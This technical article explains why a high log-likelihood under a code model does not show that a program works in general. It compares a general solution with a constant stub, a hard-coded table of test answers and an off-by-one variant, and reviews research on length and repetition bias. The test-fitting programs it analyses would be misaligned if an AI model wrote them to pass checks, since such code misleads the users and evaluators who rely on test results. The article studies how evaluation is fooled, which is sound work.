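# Why high code likelihood does not imply generality

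## How a language model scores a program, and what generality means

A language model trained on source code can assign a probability to any program, whether or not the model wrote it. Programmers and researchers use that probability, usually as a logarithm, to compare programs. When a model has produced several answers to the same programming task, a tool can keep only the most probable one. This saves the work of running the programs, but it assumes that a more probable program is also more likely to do what the task requires on every input it may receive. A high probability does not establish that a program works beyond the cases someone has checked, although probable code is often correct.

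### From tokens to a score

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word, a bracket, or a run of spaces. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after `return` in a Python function that answers a yes-or-no question, the model might assign high probabilities to `True` and `False` and a very low one to `banana`.

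The chain rule of probability turns these single steps into a probability for a whole text, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, explain. Write *x* for the prompt (here, the description of the task) and *y* for a program of *n* tokens. The probability of the program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on all the tokens before it:

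$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every factor is at most 1, so the product soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Logarithms solve the problem by turning the product into a sum. The result is the summed log-likelihood:

$$S(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A program's total log-probability is never above zero, and each further token either lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The last token is normally a marker for the end of the text. Jurafsky and Martin note that without this marker, the probabilities would sum to one separately for each text length, instead of once over texts of all lengths. Ending the program therefore adds its own log-probability to the total, as any other token does.

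Because longer texts get lower probabilities, the sum is awkward for comparing programs of different lengths. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives the averaged log-likelihood, also known as length-normalized likelihood:

$$A(y \mid x) = \frac{S(y \mid x)}{n}$$

Many papers report perplexity instead. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, which in the notation above is

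$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\bigl(-A(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

A perplexity of 3 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among three equally probable tokens. Perplexity expresses the average log-likelihood on a different scale and falls as the log-likelihood rises, so ranking programs from lowest to highest perplexity always gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest average log-likelihood.

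The summed and average log-likelihoods can rank programs differently. Suppose one program has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and another has eight tokens with probability 0.85 each. The short program has a sum of about −1.13 and an average of −0.28, while the long one has a sum of −1.30 and an average of −0.16. The sum therefore ranks the short program first, and the average ranks the long one first. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) observed in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation* that, on real samples, the sum is biased towards short programs and the average towards long ones.

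Neither score is an absolute measure. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models have the same vocabulary. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) extends the warning to pieces of code that a tokenizer splits differently. Scoring all the candidates with one model and one prompt removes the vocabulary problem but does not entirely remove the tokenization problem.

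### Why people rank programs by likelihood

Reranking means sampling many candidates and choosing one by a score. The technique is older than large language models. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of text generation methods by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), traces it to parsing and speech recognition. For code, Zhang and colleagues describe sampling 25 to 100 programs from the model for one task and returning the one with the highest likelihood.

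Likelihood is one of several ways to score a program. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups the alternatives into methods that estimate how closely a program's meaning matches the task description, methods that run the candidates against tests, and methods that ask another language model to judge them. These all need additional tools, whereas likelihood needs only the probabilities that the model computed while writing the program. Not every provider makes those probabilities available, so Yang and colleagues could not score programs this way for GPT-5 and the two other models that they used through a commercial interface.

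Likelihood is most clearly useful when there are no tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the code model Codex, gives the example of autocomplete. A programmer in the middle of a line has written no unit tests (small checks that compare a program's output with the expected one) and wants to see only one suggestion. When only one sample could be shown, picking the one with the highest averaged log-likelihood did better than picking at random. Computing a likelihood also avoids the security risk of running unknown code. Chen and colleagues had to build an isolated environment before they could safely test what their model wrote.

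An older reason to score code by likelihood is to find bugs. Programmers repeat themselves a great deal, so code is fairly predictable, and *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) starts from the suspicion that improbable code "might be wrong". It measured entropy, which is the averaged log-likelihood with its sign reversed. High-entropy code was more likely to appear in bug-fixing changes, and buggy code tended to become more predictable after it was repaired. *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) applied the idea to automatic program repair by testing the candidate fixes with the lowest entropy first. Correct fixes had somewhat lower entropy on average than fixes that only passed the tests. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) used a related score to rank fixes before running any tests, which avoided testing an average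 of 24 fixes per bug.

Likelihood works as a guard against some ways of cheating on tests but fails badly against others. It is reasonable to expect a model trained on ordinary code to assign low likelihood to a program that games its tests, for example by listing the expected answers, because such a program should look unusual. This expectation sometimes fails, partly because code can look ordinary without working.

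### Passing tests, working in general, looking ordinary

A task has a set *V* of valid inputs and an intended output *f\**(*v*) for each input *v*. A program *y* computes a function *f<sub>y</sub>*. The tests cover a finite set *T* of inputs, usually a tiny part of *V*. The program passes the tests if *f<sub>y</sub>*(*v*) = *f\**(*v*) for every *v* in *T*. It is a general program if the same equation holds for every *v* in *V*. A program that passes the tests but gives a wrong answer elsewhere in *V* is a test-fitting program.

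The definition depends on which inputs count as valid, and task descriptions are often vague about this. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding explicit conditions to each problem, such as that a number must be greater than zero. A program's behavior on inputs that break these conditions does not count against it.

If the tests are correct, a general program passes them, but a program that passes them may not be general. Liu and colleagues took HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with fewer than ten tests each on average, and gave it 80 times as many tests. Measured success rates across 26 models fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts per problem were counted. One program that failed the added tests, written by ChatGPT, should have returned the common elements of two lists in sorted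 order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a data structure that does not keep order, but its output happened to be right on the original tests.

Larger tasks have the same weakness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 audit that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues, and found 345 patches that had been wrongly counted as passing. Program repair researchers have long called such patches overfitting, and *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) also uses the term for fixes written by language models.

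Looking like code people write is another separate property, called familiarity here. It is how closely a string, in its context, resembles the model's training text. Likelihood tracks familiarity fairly directly, because training raises the probability of that text. Familiar code may have other virtues, but it need not. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), which aimed for fast code, found that a program's log-probability indicated how common its strategy was, not how fast it ran. Among samples already known to be correct, choosing the least probable worked better than choosing the most probable.

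Likelihood is a property of a program's text, whereas generality is a property of the function that the text computes. Many texts can compute the same function, which *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) gives as a reason why comparing programs by their wording can fail. All the programs that compute the same function form a behaviour class. Renaming a variable changes a program's score but leaves it in the same class. Replacing `<` with `<=` hardly changes the text, yet it may move the program to another class. This swap is a standard way to plant a subtle bug and check whether tests catch it, and Liu and colleagues use it as their example of the practice.

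The formulas for *S* and *A* contain the tokens and the prompt, and *f<sub>y</sub>* appears in neither. A model may well have learned a good deal about what code does, and that knowledge can influence its probabilities, but nothing in the calculation guarantees it. There is a further complication. The chance that a sampled program computes a particular function *f* is the total over its whole class:

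$$P(f \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, f_y = f} p(y \mid x)$$

If there are a thousand common ways to write a correct function, together they can hold most of the total probability even though each one scores below a single popular wrong program. Reranking by likelihood scores each version separately, so it would place the wrong program above every correct version.

### Four programs that pass the same twenty tests

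A variant of `has_close_elements`, the first problem in HumanEval, illustrates these distinctions. The *HumanEval* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation tool, reproduces the original problem with its solution and most of its tests. The original task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer to each other than a given threshold. In the variant, two numbers exactly the threshold apart also count as close.

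The prompt for the variant contains the function's name, its two arguments and that one-sentence description. It leaves out the two worked examples in the original, one of which has the answer `False`. A valid input is any list of finite numbers, including an empty one, and any finite threshold. "Distance" means the value that Python's subtraction gives, including any rounding.

Twenty tests are visible, about twice the HumanEval average. The correct answer to all of them is `True`, and no test contains two numbers that differ by exactly the threshold. The suite is deliberately unbalanced, but each test is correct.

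Program A is general:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for idx, elem in enumerate(numbers):
        for idx2, elem2 in enumerate(numbers):  # compare every pair
            if idx != idx2:                     # but no number with itself
                distance = abs(elem - elem2)
                if distance <= threshold:       # "at most"
                    return True
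    return False
```

Program B ignores its input:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    return True
```

Program C lists the twenty tests one by one and answers `False` to everything else:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    if numbers == [1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2] and threshold == 0.3:
        return True
    if numbers == [1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0] and threshold == 0.3:
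        return True
    # ... eighteen more tests in the same form ...
    return False
```

Program D is the original benchmark solution, which also appears on the dataset card that OpenAI publishes for HumanEval. Only the comments are new:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for idx, elem in enumerate(numbers):
        for idx2, elem2 in enumerate(numbers):  # compare every pair
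            if idx != idx2:                     # but no number with itself
                distance = abs(elem - elem2)
                if distance < threshold:        # "closer than"
                    return True
    return False
```

All four programs return `True` on all twenty tests. Three further inputs, none of them among the tests, separate the general program from the others:

| List | Threshold | Correct answer | A | B | C | D |
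|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] | 0.5 | False | False | **True** | False | False |
| [7.0, 7.25] | 0.5 | True | True | True | **False** | True |
| [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] | 1.0 | True | True | True | **False** | **False** |

Wrong answers are in bold. B fails whenever no two numbers are close, and C fails on every close pair outside its list. If the last line of C were `return True`, C would compute the same function as B, but its body would be forty-one lines long instead of one.

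D is the hardest of the three to catch. It differs from A by a single character, solves a closely related problem, and fails only when the closest two numbers in the list differ by exactly the threshold. A few random lists would probably expose B and C, but thousands might not expose D, because two random decimals rarely differ by exactly that amount.

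## Why summed likelihood favours empty and constant programs

All four programs in the running example pass the same twenty tests, so a tool that must return one of them needs another way to choose. If it uses the summed log-likelihood, it may well return program B, which returns `True` for every input. B is short, and every token lowers the sum. There is also almost no other way to write a program that does what B does, whereas a real solution can be written in thousands of equivalent ways, each with a small share of the probability.

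### The cost of each token

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) points out that in practice every additional token lowers the sum of log-probabilities. This is because the models compute their probabilities with softmax, which never gives any token a probability of exactly 1.

The figures below are made up for illustration. The prompt supplies the function's header, so only the body counts. Program B's body has three tokens: `return`, `True` and the end marker. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.50, whose logarithms add up to about −3.8. Suppose also that program A has 40 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.25, or a probability of about 0.78.

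| Program | Tokens | Average per token | Sum | Probability of the whole string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (constant) | 3 | −1.27 | −3.8 | 0.022 |
| A (general) | 40 | −0.25 | −10 | 0.000045 |

A's tokens are much easier to predict than B's, but A has 37 more of them, so B is about 490 times as probable. A would match B only if each of its tokens had a probability of about 0.91. A 400-token program would need about 0.99 per token. B outscores any program of more than 15 tokens if each of that program's tokens has a probability of 0.78.

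A short program does not always have the higher sum, because the sum includes the log-probability of the end marker. If the end marker after `return True` had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.50, B's sum would fall to about −10, level with A's. In real code, however, the function is likely to end there, since a statement straight after the `return` would never run.

The same effect lowers the summed likelihood of program C, whose list of test cases takes up forty-one lines. It doesn't help separate A from D, because they differ by one character and probably have the same number of tokens.

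### Many versions of one function

B's other advantage is that the sum scores each version of a correct program separately. For program A, ten plausible names for each of four variables already give 10,000 versions, before anyone replaces the nested loops with a sort. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of these versions has the same probability as A and that together they make up A's whole behaviour class. Their total probability is

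$$10{,}000 \times e^{-10} \approx 0.45$$

B's class has far fewer members that anyone would write. `return 1 == 1` computes the same function, but programmers have little reason to write it, so the class total stays close to B's own 0.022. A sample from this model is therefore about twenty times as likely to be a general program as to be B. Ranking individual programs by summed likelihood still puts B above all 10,000 correct versions.

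Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, while studying how language models answer multiple-choice questions. Different wordings of the same answer compete for a fixed amount of probability, so scoring each string separately puts answers with many paraphrases at a disadvantage. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 assigns "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the list offers "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" scores higher.

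A trivial change of wording can change an answer's score. As a reason why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. Holtzman and colleagues could remove this competition between wordings by scoring in the opposite direction, measuring how probable the bar's closing was given each reason. Both reasons then scored about −12. Over a whole set of such questions, the reversal raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model from 69.0% to 73.0%, but lowered that of the largest GPT-3 model from 85.2% to 83.6%. Splitting probability between wordings is therefore only one of several reasons why the most probable answer can be wrong.

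According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the competition cannot change which option comes first if all the strings outside the list of options have less total probability than the gap between the two most probable options. The running example is far from meeting this condition. With A and B as the options, the gap is about 0.022, while A's other versions alone have a total probability of about 0.45.

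In *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022) started from the same hypothesis for code, that a model spreads its probability over many programs with the same function. They therefore ran the candidates and compared the outputs, so that differently written programs could count as agreeing.

### The empty translation

Machine translation researchers encountered the most extreme form of this bias. Brown and colleagues complained in 1990 that their statistical translation scoring "improperly favored" short English strings. Designers later added a bonus for each word. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) quote the 1990 complaint at the start of *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, their study of the problem in neural networks.

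The shortest possible translation is empty and consists of the end marker alone. Stahlberg and Byrne measured how often it was the most probable output. Translation systems normally use beam search, which extends only a few of the best partial translations at a time and can therefore miss the most probable complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search instead. Because the summed log-likelihood can only fall as a text grows, their program could safely abandon any partial translation whose sum dropped below that of the best complete translation so far.

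An exact search for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences returned an empty translation for 51.8% of them. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, the exact search scored 2.1. Beam search, the usual method, scored 30.3 when it kept ten partial translations, largely because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

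The problem grew with the length of the source sentence, and above 40 tokens the best-scoring translation was almost always empty. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were only slightly longer than that, so the bias was evidently towards short outputs in general.

The models gave empty outputs real probability, which is odd because systems like these see no empty translations in training. Shi, Xiao and Knight found two causes. One is label smoothing, a training technique that aims for slightly less than full confidence in each correct token. In their example, a 20-word English translation of a German sentence has a summed log-probability of about −8.0 without label smoothing, higher than the empty output's sum of about −8.9. With label smoothing, the translation's sum drops to about −10.2, below the empty output's sum of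 about −9.4. The translation loses a little on each of its twenty tokens, while the empty output has only one token.

The other cause is that sentences of every length end with the same marker. A model that has learned to produce this marker after five, ten or thirty words also gives it some probability at the start. When Shi, Xiao and Knight used a separate end marker for each length, the share of empty outputs in a German-to-English test of 200 sentences fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. Code models are in a similar situation, since one end marker usually serves both one-line functions and long ones. Their training data also contains many real one-line functions and unfinished stubs, so a nearly empty program is less unusual for them than an empty translation is for a translation model.

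### A rare output can still be the most probable one

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the models for these results. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blamed searching for the single most probable output. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models for six translation directions. Depending on the direction, at least one sample was empty for 7.2% to 29.1% of sentences held back from the training data, and for 2.8% to 33.3% of sentences in separate test sets. When an empty output appeared, it appeared only 1.2 times in 1,000 samples on average.

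An output this rare can still be the most likely one because every alternative is even rarer. For 37.0% of the held-out English sentences, all 1,000 German samples were different. The samples also matched human translations fairly well in length, so the models had not learned to write translations that were too short. On this point the evidence favours Eikema and Aziz, although the experiments with end markers show that details of training also contribute.

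Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, go further and show that even a perfectly trained model can have a useless output at the top of its ranking. Suppose a task has *N* equally probable good outputs, and a fraction *ε* of the training examples contain one of *k* equally probable bad outputs instead. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly gives each good output a probability of (1 − *ε*)/*N* and each bad one *ε*/*k*. A bad output is then the most probable one whenever

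$$\varepsilon > \frac{k}{N + k}$$

In their example of a short sentence with 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, more than a third of the data would have to be bad for a bad output to become more likely than any single good translation. For a scientific abstract that one could write in 2<sup>100</sup> ways, the threshold is about 8 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. One bad example in a trillion would be far more than enough, yet anyone sampling from the model would almost never see the bad output.

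In the running example, with 10,000 versions of program A and one constant program, the formula gives a threshold of one in 10,001. If slightly more than one in 10,000 functions written for such a prompt were a `return True` stub, even a model that matched the frequencies exactly would rank the stub first. Better training would therefore not remove the problem.

Yoshida and colleagues also repeated the exact search on newer and larger models. The most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further on full answers to users' requests. LLaMA's non-empty responses mostly came from factual questions with a single answer. Open-ended prompts more often produced empty responses, as the argument about the number of good outputs predicts.

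One of their translation examples also shows that length alone does not determine the ranking. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the best 12-token translation had a summed log-likelihood of −9.60, higher than the best 10-token translation at −10.63. The empty output scored higher than both, at −7.91.

### Why more samples can make the choice worse

A program that the model rarely generates will usually be missing from a small pool of samples. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct program, but also more likely to contain B, which ranks first whenever it is in the pool.

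The illustrative figures allow an exact calculation. Let *a* ≈ 0.45 be the total probability of A's class and *b* ≈ 0.022 that of B, and assume that every other wrong program scores below A's versions. Reranking *n* samples by the sum then returns a correct program only if the pool contains at least one version of A and no copy of B. The probability of this is

$$(1-b)^n - (1-a-b)^n$$

| Samples in the pool | Chance that B is among them | Chance that the sum picks a correct program |
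|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 5 | 11% | 85% |
| 25 | 43% | 57% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |

A random choice from the pool would be right 45% of the time, whatever the pool's size. Reranking is much better than that with five samples but much worse with a hundred. The pool size at which it becomes worse than random choice depends on how often the model writes the trivial program.

Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of decline with Codex on a set of short Python problems. Accuracy fell as the pools of samples became large, for both the summed and the averaged score. They attribute this to the greater chance that a larger pool contains useless programs with high scores, though their plot of accuracy against the number of samples does not establish the cause.

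Shi, Fried and colleagues got different results when they also sampled from Codex, for tasks in Python, the database language SQL and the command language Bash. Most of their selection methods improved as the pool grew, but they describe one exception, the averaged score, which got steadily worse. They included three worked examples in each prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues included none in this experiment. Worked examples may make trivial programs rarer, which would delay the decline until the pool was larger. The table above shows a rise and then a fall, so the two results need not conflict.

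### Planted programs

Zhang and colleagues plotted scores against program length and found that many of the short programs with high summed likelihood contained only a `return` or a `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing.

To test the scores, they added three useless programs to the real samples for each problem. The body of the first was a bare `return`. The second had fifty lines that printed the numbers from 1 to 50. The third contained only a comment repeating the task description. They then ranked all the programs three ways, by summed likelihood, by average likelihood, and by the Reviewer score, which is the likelihood of the task description given the program. For each useless program they computed the mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the program's position in the ranking, averaged over all problems. A value of 1 means the program always came first.

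Each score had its own weakness:

| Planted program | Score that ranked it high |
|---|---|
| Bare `return` | Sum |
| Fifty print lines | Average |
| Copied task description | Reviewer score |

The directions of the effects are clear, but the exact values appear only in a chart, and the paper gives the size of the pool as 25 in one sentence and 125 in the next. Because the researchers inserted the programs themselves, the experiment shows how such a program scores once it is in the pool, but not how often Codex would write one.

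Another of their results suggests that Codex did this often enough to matter. On HumanEval, choosing by the sum gave a correct program for 38.1% of the problems, while choosing at random gave one for 48.0%. When Zhang and colleagues filtered out trivial and repetitive programs before choosing, the result improved by about seven points for the sum and only about one for random choice. Chen and colleagues had already found in 2021 that choosing by the sum could be slightly worse than choosing at random.

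This evidence comes from Codex models of 2021 and 2022, several generations old. Current models have had much more training on complete answers, which seems to make empty outputs less probable, judging by the figures for Alpaca and Guanaco. But this training may not change the ranking. If it cut B's probability from 0.022 to 0.0001, B's sum would be about −9.2, still above A's −10. B would still win in the pools where it appeared, but it would appear in only about 1% of pools of 100 samples, so the practical risk would be much smaller.

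Recent work continues to treat the length bias as a fact to correct for. Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026), in *Decaf*, studied decompilation, the task of turning a compiled program back into readable source code. One of their baselines ranks 32 candidates by log-likelihood, but with a length penalty. It divides the sum *S* by a number that grows more slowly than the program's length *n*:

$$\frac{S}{\left(\frac{5+n}{6}\right)^{0.6}}$$

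Ranking with the penalty raised the share of correct functions by 3 to 15 percentage points over taking a single sample, in all six settings where it could be tested. The comparison did not include ranking by the raw sum, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the penalty.

In the running example, the correction is just strong enough to rank the general program, A, first. A's score becomes about −2.98 and B's about −3.20. If A had 80 tokens at the same −0.25 each, its score would be about −4.08, and B would rank first again.

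## Why averaging per token favours repetitive code and tables of cases

Dividing the summed log-likelihood by the number of tokens puts program A back ahead of program B, at −0.25 per token against −1.27. Zhang and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with introducing this correction for code. The correction would be fair if every token had about the same log-likelihood, because a program twice as long would then have twice the sum and the same average.

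Some tokens are far easier to predict than others, and a long program can contain many easy ones. Many of the long programs that the average favoured in Zhang and colleagues' samples contained repetitive code. A line becomes much easier to predict when a copy of it appears a few lines above.

### How copies raise the average

Suppose a program consists of one block of *m* tokens, written *k* times. The first copy has an average log-probability of *a* per token. Each later copy has an average of *b*, which is closer to zero. The sum is *m*(*a* + (*k* − 1)*b*), and dividing it by the *mk* tokens gives

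$$A(y \mid x) = \frac{a + (k-1)\,b}{k} = b + \frac{a-b}{k}$$

The last term shrinks as *k* grows, so the average approaches *b*, however improbable the first copy was. With made-up values of *a* = −1 and *b* = −0.02 and a block of ten tokens, the scores are:

| Copies | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −1 |
| 5 | −10.8 | −0.216 |
| 10 | −11.8 | −0.118 |
| 50 | −19.8 | −0.040 |

Five copies are enough to raise the average above program A's −0.25. With fifty copies, the average is within 0.04 of zero, the highest possible score. But each copy slightly lowers the sum. This is why the planted program of fifty print lines ranked high by the average but not by the sum.

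Adding any text, not only an exact copy, raises the average if the new tokens have a higher average than the existing program. For example, adding a 40-token comment at −0.05 per token to program A would lower its sum from −10 to −12 but raise its average from −0.25 to −0.15, without changing what the program does.

Padding can also raise the average log-probability of a bad program. Suppose program B's `return True` came after twenty copies of a ten-token comment, with the log-probabilities in the table and no effect on B's own tokens. The first copy would contribute −10, the other nineteen −3.8 together, and B's own three tokens another −3.8. The total of −17.6 over 203 tokens gives an average of about −0.09, well above A's, even though B still ignores its input.

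The end marker does little to prevent this. In the middle of a long run of copies, a model may give the marker a probability of only one in a thousand, which lowers the total log-likelihood by 6.9. That would greatly reduce the average for a short program, but it reduces the average for a 500-token program by only about 0.014. A program that runs into the length limit avoids even that reduction because it has no end marker.

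### Why later copies cost so little

The argument depends on *b* being close to zero. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies why this happens in ordinary prose. In its example, "I love oranges . I love", the model can predict "oranges" next by copying what followed the first "I love".

Copying is usually useful because names and set phrases recur throughout real documents, and code is even more repetitive. In *Code Copycat Conundrum*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 3.3% of three-word sequences in human solutions to Python problems were repeats, and they cite 0.88% for human prose.

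Xu and colleagues trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, which contains more than 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources: Wikipedia articles held back from training, a collection of books, and strings of randomly chosen tokens. They repeated each sentence 100 times, fed the result to the model, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

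After one repeat, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. The random strings showed the same pattern, so the effect did not depend on the text making sense. Sentences that were more probable to begin with climbed faster and levelled off higher. This is a particular problem for text that a model has written by choosing probable tokens.

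People rarely repeat a sentence immediately (only about 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before), so the model had almost no examples of long runs of repetition to learn from. Xu and colleagues suggest that it had learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier, but they leave the deeper cause open.

Their results show that later copies are much more probable than the first, but they do not give a value for *b*. The ceilings appear only in charts, and they are averages of probabilities, whereas *b* is an average of logarithms. The two can differ greatly. If nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.01, the average probability is 0.94, whose logarithm is −0.06, but the average of the logarithms is −0.24 because the improbable token has a much larger effect on it.

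The effect can also be avoided. Xu and colleagues trained the model further on artificially repeated sentences, aiming to halve each token's probability from one copy to the next. After this training, the probabilities dropped quickly as the copies accumulated, and the model's perplexity on normal text improved slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3. For a model like this, *b* could fall below *a*, and repetition would then lower the average instead of raising it.

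Program C repeats the same structure with a different list in each case. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation*, call this structural repetition and report that it is more common in generated code than exact copying. In one of their examples, the code model CodeLlama wrote a long chain of `elif` branches (Python's keyword for further conditions), each with its own condition and contents. The average probability of the tokens in a branch tended to rise as the chain grew, and so did the probability of `elif`. This is only one example, with its values shown in a chart, but it has almost the same form as program C.

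In another of their examples, the model had to count the prime hexadecimal digits in a string. It wrote line after line, each removing one number from a list, first 0, then 10, and eventually 22, 23, 24 and so on, until it ran out of tokens. The program was useless, even though each new line was easy to predict from the one before.

Models can also assign high probability to tokens they copy from the prompt. In *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models*, Codex repaired Java bugs in two settings that can be roughly compared. When it rewrote a whole faulty function given in the prompt, the correct repairs had an average log probability of −0.04 per token, or a probability of about 0.96. When it wrote only the one line that had to change, the average was −0.19. The difference is probably because most of a rewritten function is copied from the prompt, although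 the two settings also covered different sets of bugs.

### A table of cases against a general rule

Program C can now be compared with program A. Suppose that each case in C takes 20 tokens, that the first case averages −0.5 per token, and that the later ones average −0.05. The first case then costs 10 and each later one costs 1. Leaving out the closing `return False`, a table of *k* cases has the scores

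$$S = -(9+k), \qquad A = -\frac{9+k}{20k}$$

| Program | Tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (general) | 40 | −10 | −0.25 |
| Table with 1 case | 20 | −10 | −0.50 |
| Table with 2 cases | 40 | −11 | −0.275 |
| Table with 3 cases | 60 | −12 | −0.20 |
| Table with 20 cases (C) | 400 | −29 | −0.0725 |
| Table with 100 cases | 2,000 | −109 | −0.0545 |

When the table has three or more cases, the per-token average ranks it above A, while the sum ranks it below A from two cases on. With twenty cases, the table (C) has a much better average than A, even though the whole string is about 180 million times less probable. A sampler would hardly ever produce C, but if C is in the pool, the average ranks it first.

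More tests make this worse. A program that lists the tests grows with them, and each new case brings its average closer to −0.05, while A's score stays the same. Extra tests help to expose test-fitting programs only if the program's author, human or model, has not seen them.

If its last line were `return True`, C would be a long version of program B. The sum would rank B first, then A, then the long version, and the average would reverse that order. If both versions are in the pool, one of them will outrank A, the general program, whichever score the tool uses.

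A compromise between the two scores does not necessarily help. The length penalty from *Decaf* ranked A just above B, but it gives the table with twenty cases a score of about −2.32, which beats A's −2.98. The table would need about seventy cases to score below A. A penalty like this eventually lowers the scores of very long tables, unlike the plain average, but most benchmark problems have far fewer than seventy tests.

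All of this depends on how cheap the later cases are. Write *r* for the general program's average. If *b* is higher than *r*, the table overtakes the general program once

$$k > \frac{a-b}{r-b}$$

Both *a* − *b* and *r* − *b* are negative here, so the ratio is positive. With the values above it is 2.25, so three cases are enough. If the later cases averaged −0.2 per token instead of −0.05, the table would need seven cases. If they averaged −0.3, the table would never overtake A.

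Test values can easily be that unlikely. A digit that could equally well be any of ten has a log-probability of about −2.3. If six of the twenty tokens in a case were such digits, they alone would bring the case's average down to about −0.69, and no number of cases would be enough. The prompt in the running example does not include the tests, so a model that had not memorised them would have to guess the numbers in C.

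The figure of −0.05 makes sense only if the prompt also contains the tests, because the model can then copy the numbers. Coding agents and repair tools often have the tests in their prompts. A model can also write such a table most easily when it can see the tests, so a high average is poor evidence against hard-coding in these cases.

The comparison between A and C is a calculation, not an experiment. It shows that a table can have a higher per-token average than a general solution under plausible conditions, but not how often this happens with real models and real tables.

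### Measurements on overfitted repairs

The closest measurements concern bug fixes that pass a project's tests but are wrong. In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used an automatic repair tool to generate 1,988 fixes that passed all the tests for their bugs. They checked the fixes by hand and judged 83 correct and the other 1,905 overfitted.

They scored the fixes with the code model CodeT5-large and recorded where the first correct fix for each bug appeared in the ranking. They also did this for a subset of older bugs, for an earlier collection of fixes from 21 other tools, and for a combination of the new and earlier fixes. A lower position is better:

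| Fixes | Average number per bug | Position by sum | Position by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, all bugs | 9.64 | 4.08 | 4.67 |
| New, older bugs only | 10.69 | 4.73 | 4.65 |
| Earlier collection | 9.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| New and earlier combined | 12.87 | 3.07 | 3.47 |

The sum did better on two of the four sets, the per-token average was slightly ahead on one, and they tied on the other. Neither was very good on the full set of new fixes. If each bug had exactly one correct fix, a random order would put the correct fix at position 5.3 on average, so ranking by the per-token average gained less than one place over random order.

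Yang and colleagues attribute the sum's small advantage to its accounting for length as well as predictability. *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* reports a similar advantage and gives a similar explanation, noting that older repair methods also favour simple fixes. The sum's bias towards short programs can therefore help slightly when all the candidates are serious attempts, although it is very harmful when a bare `return` is among them. The repair tool behind the new fixes changed only one line at a time, so these results provide little evidence about long tables of cases.

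Averaging also makes small differences harder to see. When Codex rewrote whole functions, its correct repairs scored an average of −0.04 per token, repairs that passed the tests −0.05, and repairs that failed them −0.08. When it wrote single lines, the averages were −0.19, −0.28 and −0.57. The long copied parts of a function bring every average nearer to zero, so a wrong line changes the score little. If the group that passed the tests includes the correct repairs, the first two figures in each set are closer than they would be for separate groups.

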